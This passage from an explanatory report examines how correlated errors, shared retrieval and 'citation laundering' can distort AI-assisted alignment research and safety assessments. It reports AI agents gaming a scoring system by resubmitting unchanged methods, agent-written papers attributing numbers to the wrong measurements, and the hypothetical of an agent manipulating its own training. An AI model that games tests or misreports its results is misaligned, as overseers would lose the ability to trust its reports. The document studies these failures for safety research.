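Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents may share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data and the feedback that shaped them. Reviewers share human biases, and papers share methods and assumptions. Some correlations are hard to spot because papers can be correlated as a group even when no two of them seem related. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had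 ruled this out would be wrong at the same time.

They expect this problem to be worse for AI research than for human research, since agents may be more alike than people are and can produce many more papers. Training agents to win human approval also tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing oversight method has a satisfactory way to recombine the parts of a safety assessment. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim so that a person can settle it by judging a single disputed step. This works if the claim breaks down into a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment is made up of probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other fields that face this problem, such as networks that record which pieces of evidence depend on which. They also propose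 having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, so that there is less evidence to combine.

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument and don't measure how correlated real alignment research is. Their most important premise is that alignment lacks the safe trial and error that corrects mistakes in other sciences, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead to a dangerous deployment before anyone notices the error. This premise applies mainly to future systems. They acknowledge that researchers can reliably test their methods on models weaker than people, where the risk is low and misalignment is often easy to catch.

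### What shared retrieval adds

Bowkis and colleagues do not list retrieval as a source of correlation, so adding it to the argument requires separate support. Two agents from different companies, with different weights and training data, may still find and read the same web page. Replacing one of the models would not remove this connection. For instance, the theory behind the ten papers could be a claim that ten different agents all found in the same preprint.

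*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* notes that agents sharing a retrieval collection may provide much less independent information than you would expect from their number. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which all the agents read one feed. The group accepted a false rumour more than half the time, whether it decided by majority vote or left the decision to an AI judge, even though the judge could see the original material.

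*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a research system that shows how this could happen in alignment work. The system targets ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, four AI "librarians" searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the survey and proposed ways to train a small model out of the behaviour.

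The agents mostly converged on one approach to each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. But the agents also shared weights and could read one another's results, so we can't tell from the study how much of the convergence came from the survey. The convergence may not have been a mistake, since on two of the problems the agents switched to another approach when it performed better.

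Retrieval can also make agents' errors less correlated. If several models learned the same falsehood in training, an accurate page could correct some or all of them. Shared retrieval is easier to fix than shared weights, because a developer can record which pages each agent read and give different agents different collections. Shared retrieval plausibly adds some correlation, but there is no known measurement of how much it adds in alignment research.

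### Rerunning the experiment

An evaluator who distrusts a published result can sometimes rerun the experiment, which is the best answer to citation laundering. Chen and colleagues' system shows why. Each agent had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train its model, and a separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. If a false paper had got into the survey, an agent could have wasted an attempt on a method based on it, but the method would probably have scored badly and the agents would have moved on.

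For all ten problems, the top-ranked method improved the model's score on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times the size. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and on those the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

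In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. AI systems can therefore already do useful alignment research on a modern commercial model, at least when they have a test score to aim for.

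Rerunning an experiment can't show that it measures the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made things 11.9% worse on the other. Anyone who reran the original benchmark would have seen the same large improvement and might have thought the problem was mostly solved.

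Using several benchmarks avoided this problem, but the evaluation may have shared other weaknesses with the research. A Claude model both conducted and scored the audits of the small models, so a blind spot that Claude models share could have affected both the research and its assessment. Reruns can also mislead if a researcher reports only the best one. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

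Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The two papers are compatible, because Chen and colleagues show that agents do well when benchmarks measure what works, while Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about judging whether passing those benchmarks means that a system is safe.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

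A safety assessment may also rely on papers that AI agents write about their experiments. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined how well such papers match the agents' own records. They used a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge had found that only 21 of the 135 papers met its standards of research integrity.

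The team labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and compared them with the files the agents had saved. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 did appear in the agents' files, but as measurements of something else. After the team adjusted for how it chose the sample, this kind of mistake accounted for 81% of the unsupported numbers. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum-computing method, but the matching entry in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. Another credited its proposed method with a score from the method it was meant to beat.

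A mistake like this creates a bad root source that later authors can cite accurately. Searching the agent's files for the number rarely exposes the mistake; that test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Claude Opus 5.5 did better when the researchers gave it the most likely matches from the files, but it still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The researchers also wrote a program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, though even an approved number can come from a badly designed experiment. The program approved only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were properly supported.

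This problem may shrink as models improve. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, while six of the other agents had no papers that passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so this result calls for caution. But Claude Opus 5.5, judging a sample of 30 papers, also found the fewest faults in those by OpenAI's agents, although it passed twice as many papers overall.

### Checking proofs by computer

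A computer-checked proof is even less vulnerable to citation laundering than an experiment is. Software confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so the source of the idea doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Bowkis and colleagues therefore count proving a mathematical result as a crisp task.

A proof about the safety of a real AI system depends on premises about that system. For example, it might show that a monitor will catch every attempt at sabotage, provided that the monitor can see everything the agent does. Somebody then has to find out whether it can, and may rely on a document to do so. If the document is wrong about this, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't establish that the monitor will catch every attempt in the real system.

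### Asking several models

Consulting several AI models seems like getting several opinions, but their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better, and estimated how many independent judges a panel was worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges, made by prompting five small models in two ways, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one test. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

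Adding small models to a panel of frontier models raised its effective number to 3.8, but the expanded panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models' 93.3%. Accuracy depends more on how good the judges are than on the effective number, which indicates how much weight their agreement deserves.

Other tests also suggest that models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models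 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A second model can still catch an error that only the first one made. Hossain and colleagues' judges did not search the web, so their overlapping errors must have had causes other than shared search results. If they had all read the same laundered claim, they would probably have agreed even more.

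### Comparing AI with people

People make these mistakes too, so an AI assistant should be compared with the researchers it would help or replace. People wrote all of the muscle-disease papers that Greenberg studied. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists once widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", despite a lack of evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

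The few available numbers suggest that people's errors are less correlated than AI models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But this estimate comes from simple language questions and treats the people as interchangeable. It also counts an answer as wrong if it differs from what most people chose, which may favour the human judges. There is no known comparison of how correlated human and AI errors are in alignment research. An assistant that traced every citation could do better than a researcher who copied references from a review.

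### Finding, summarising, rerunning and judging

Whether a laundered claim does harm depends on the task the user gives the assistant. Tasks differ mainly in what might expose the claim.

| Task | Example | What could expose a laundered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | List the research on a method for detecting deception | Reading the papers and tracing their sources |
| Summarising | Describe what one paper found | Checking the evidence behind the paper, as well as the summary |
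| Rerunning | Repeat the paper's experiment | The new result, if the experiment measures the right thing |
| Judging | Estimate how likely a system is to be safe | Possibly nothing before the system is deployed |

Using an AI assistant to find evidence is fairly safe if someone reads what it finds. The assistant can do more harm by leaving something out, for example if copies of one report fill the search results and push out the only study that disagrees.

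Summarising can remove caveats that would have warned a reader. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that their methods largely preserve the models' general abilities. In an appendix, they explain that their check would generally miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points, and that scores for following instructions fell in all ten main experiments. An assistant could summarise the abstract accurately and leave this out, and the next writer might then report that the methods don't reduce general abilities at all.

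Rerunning the experiment protects best against laundered claims, because the result doesn't depend on who has cited them. But a rerun is less useful if the experiment doesn't fit the question well.

A laundered claim can do the most harm when an AI assistant is judging evidence. The assistant may count the claim several times and then give the user a single verdict, without showing how much of that verdict depends on one source. If the question is whether a powerful new system is safe, there may also be no safe experiment that would reveal the mistake in time.

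The harm is greatest when other evidence depends on the claim. A false belief that a method detects deception distorts every result obtained with it, while a false benchmark result distorts only one part of an assessment. In the example of the five reports, an evaluator who mistook four copies for independent tests would put the chance that the method fails at about 1% instead of the correct 69%.
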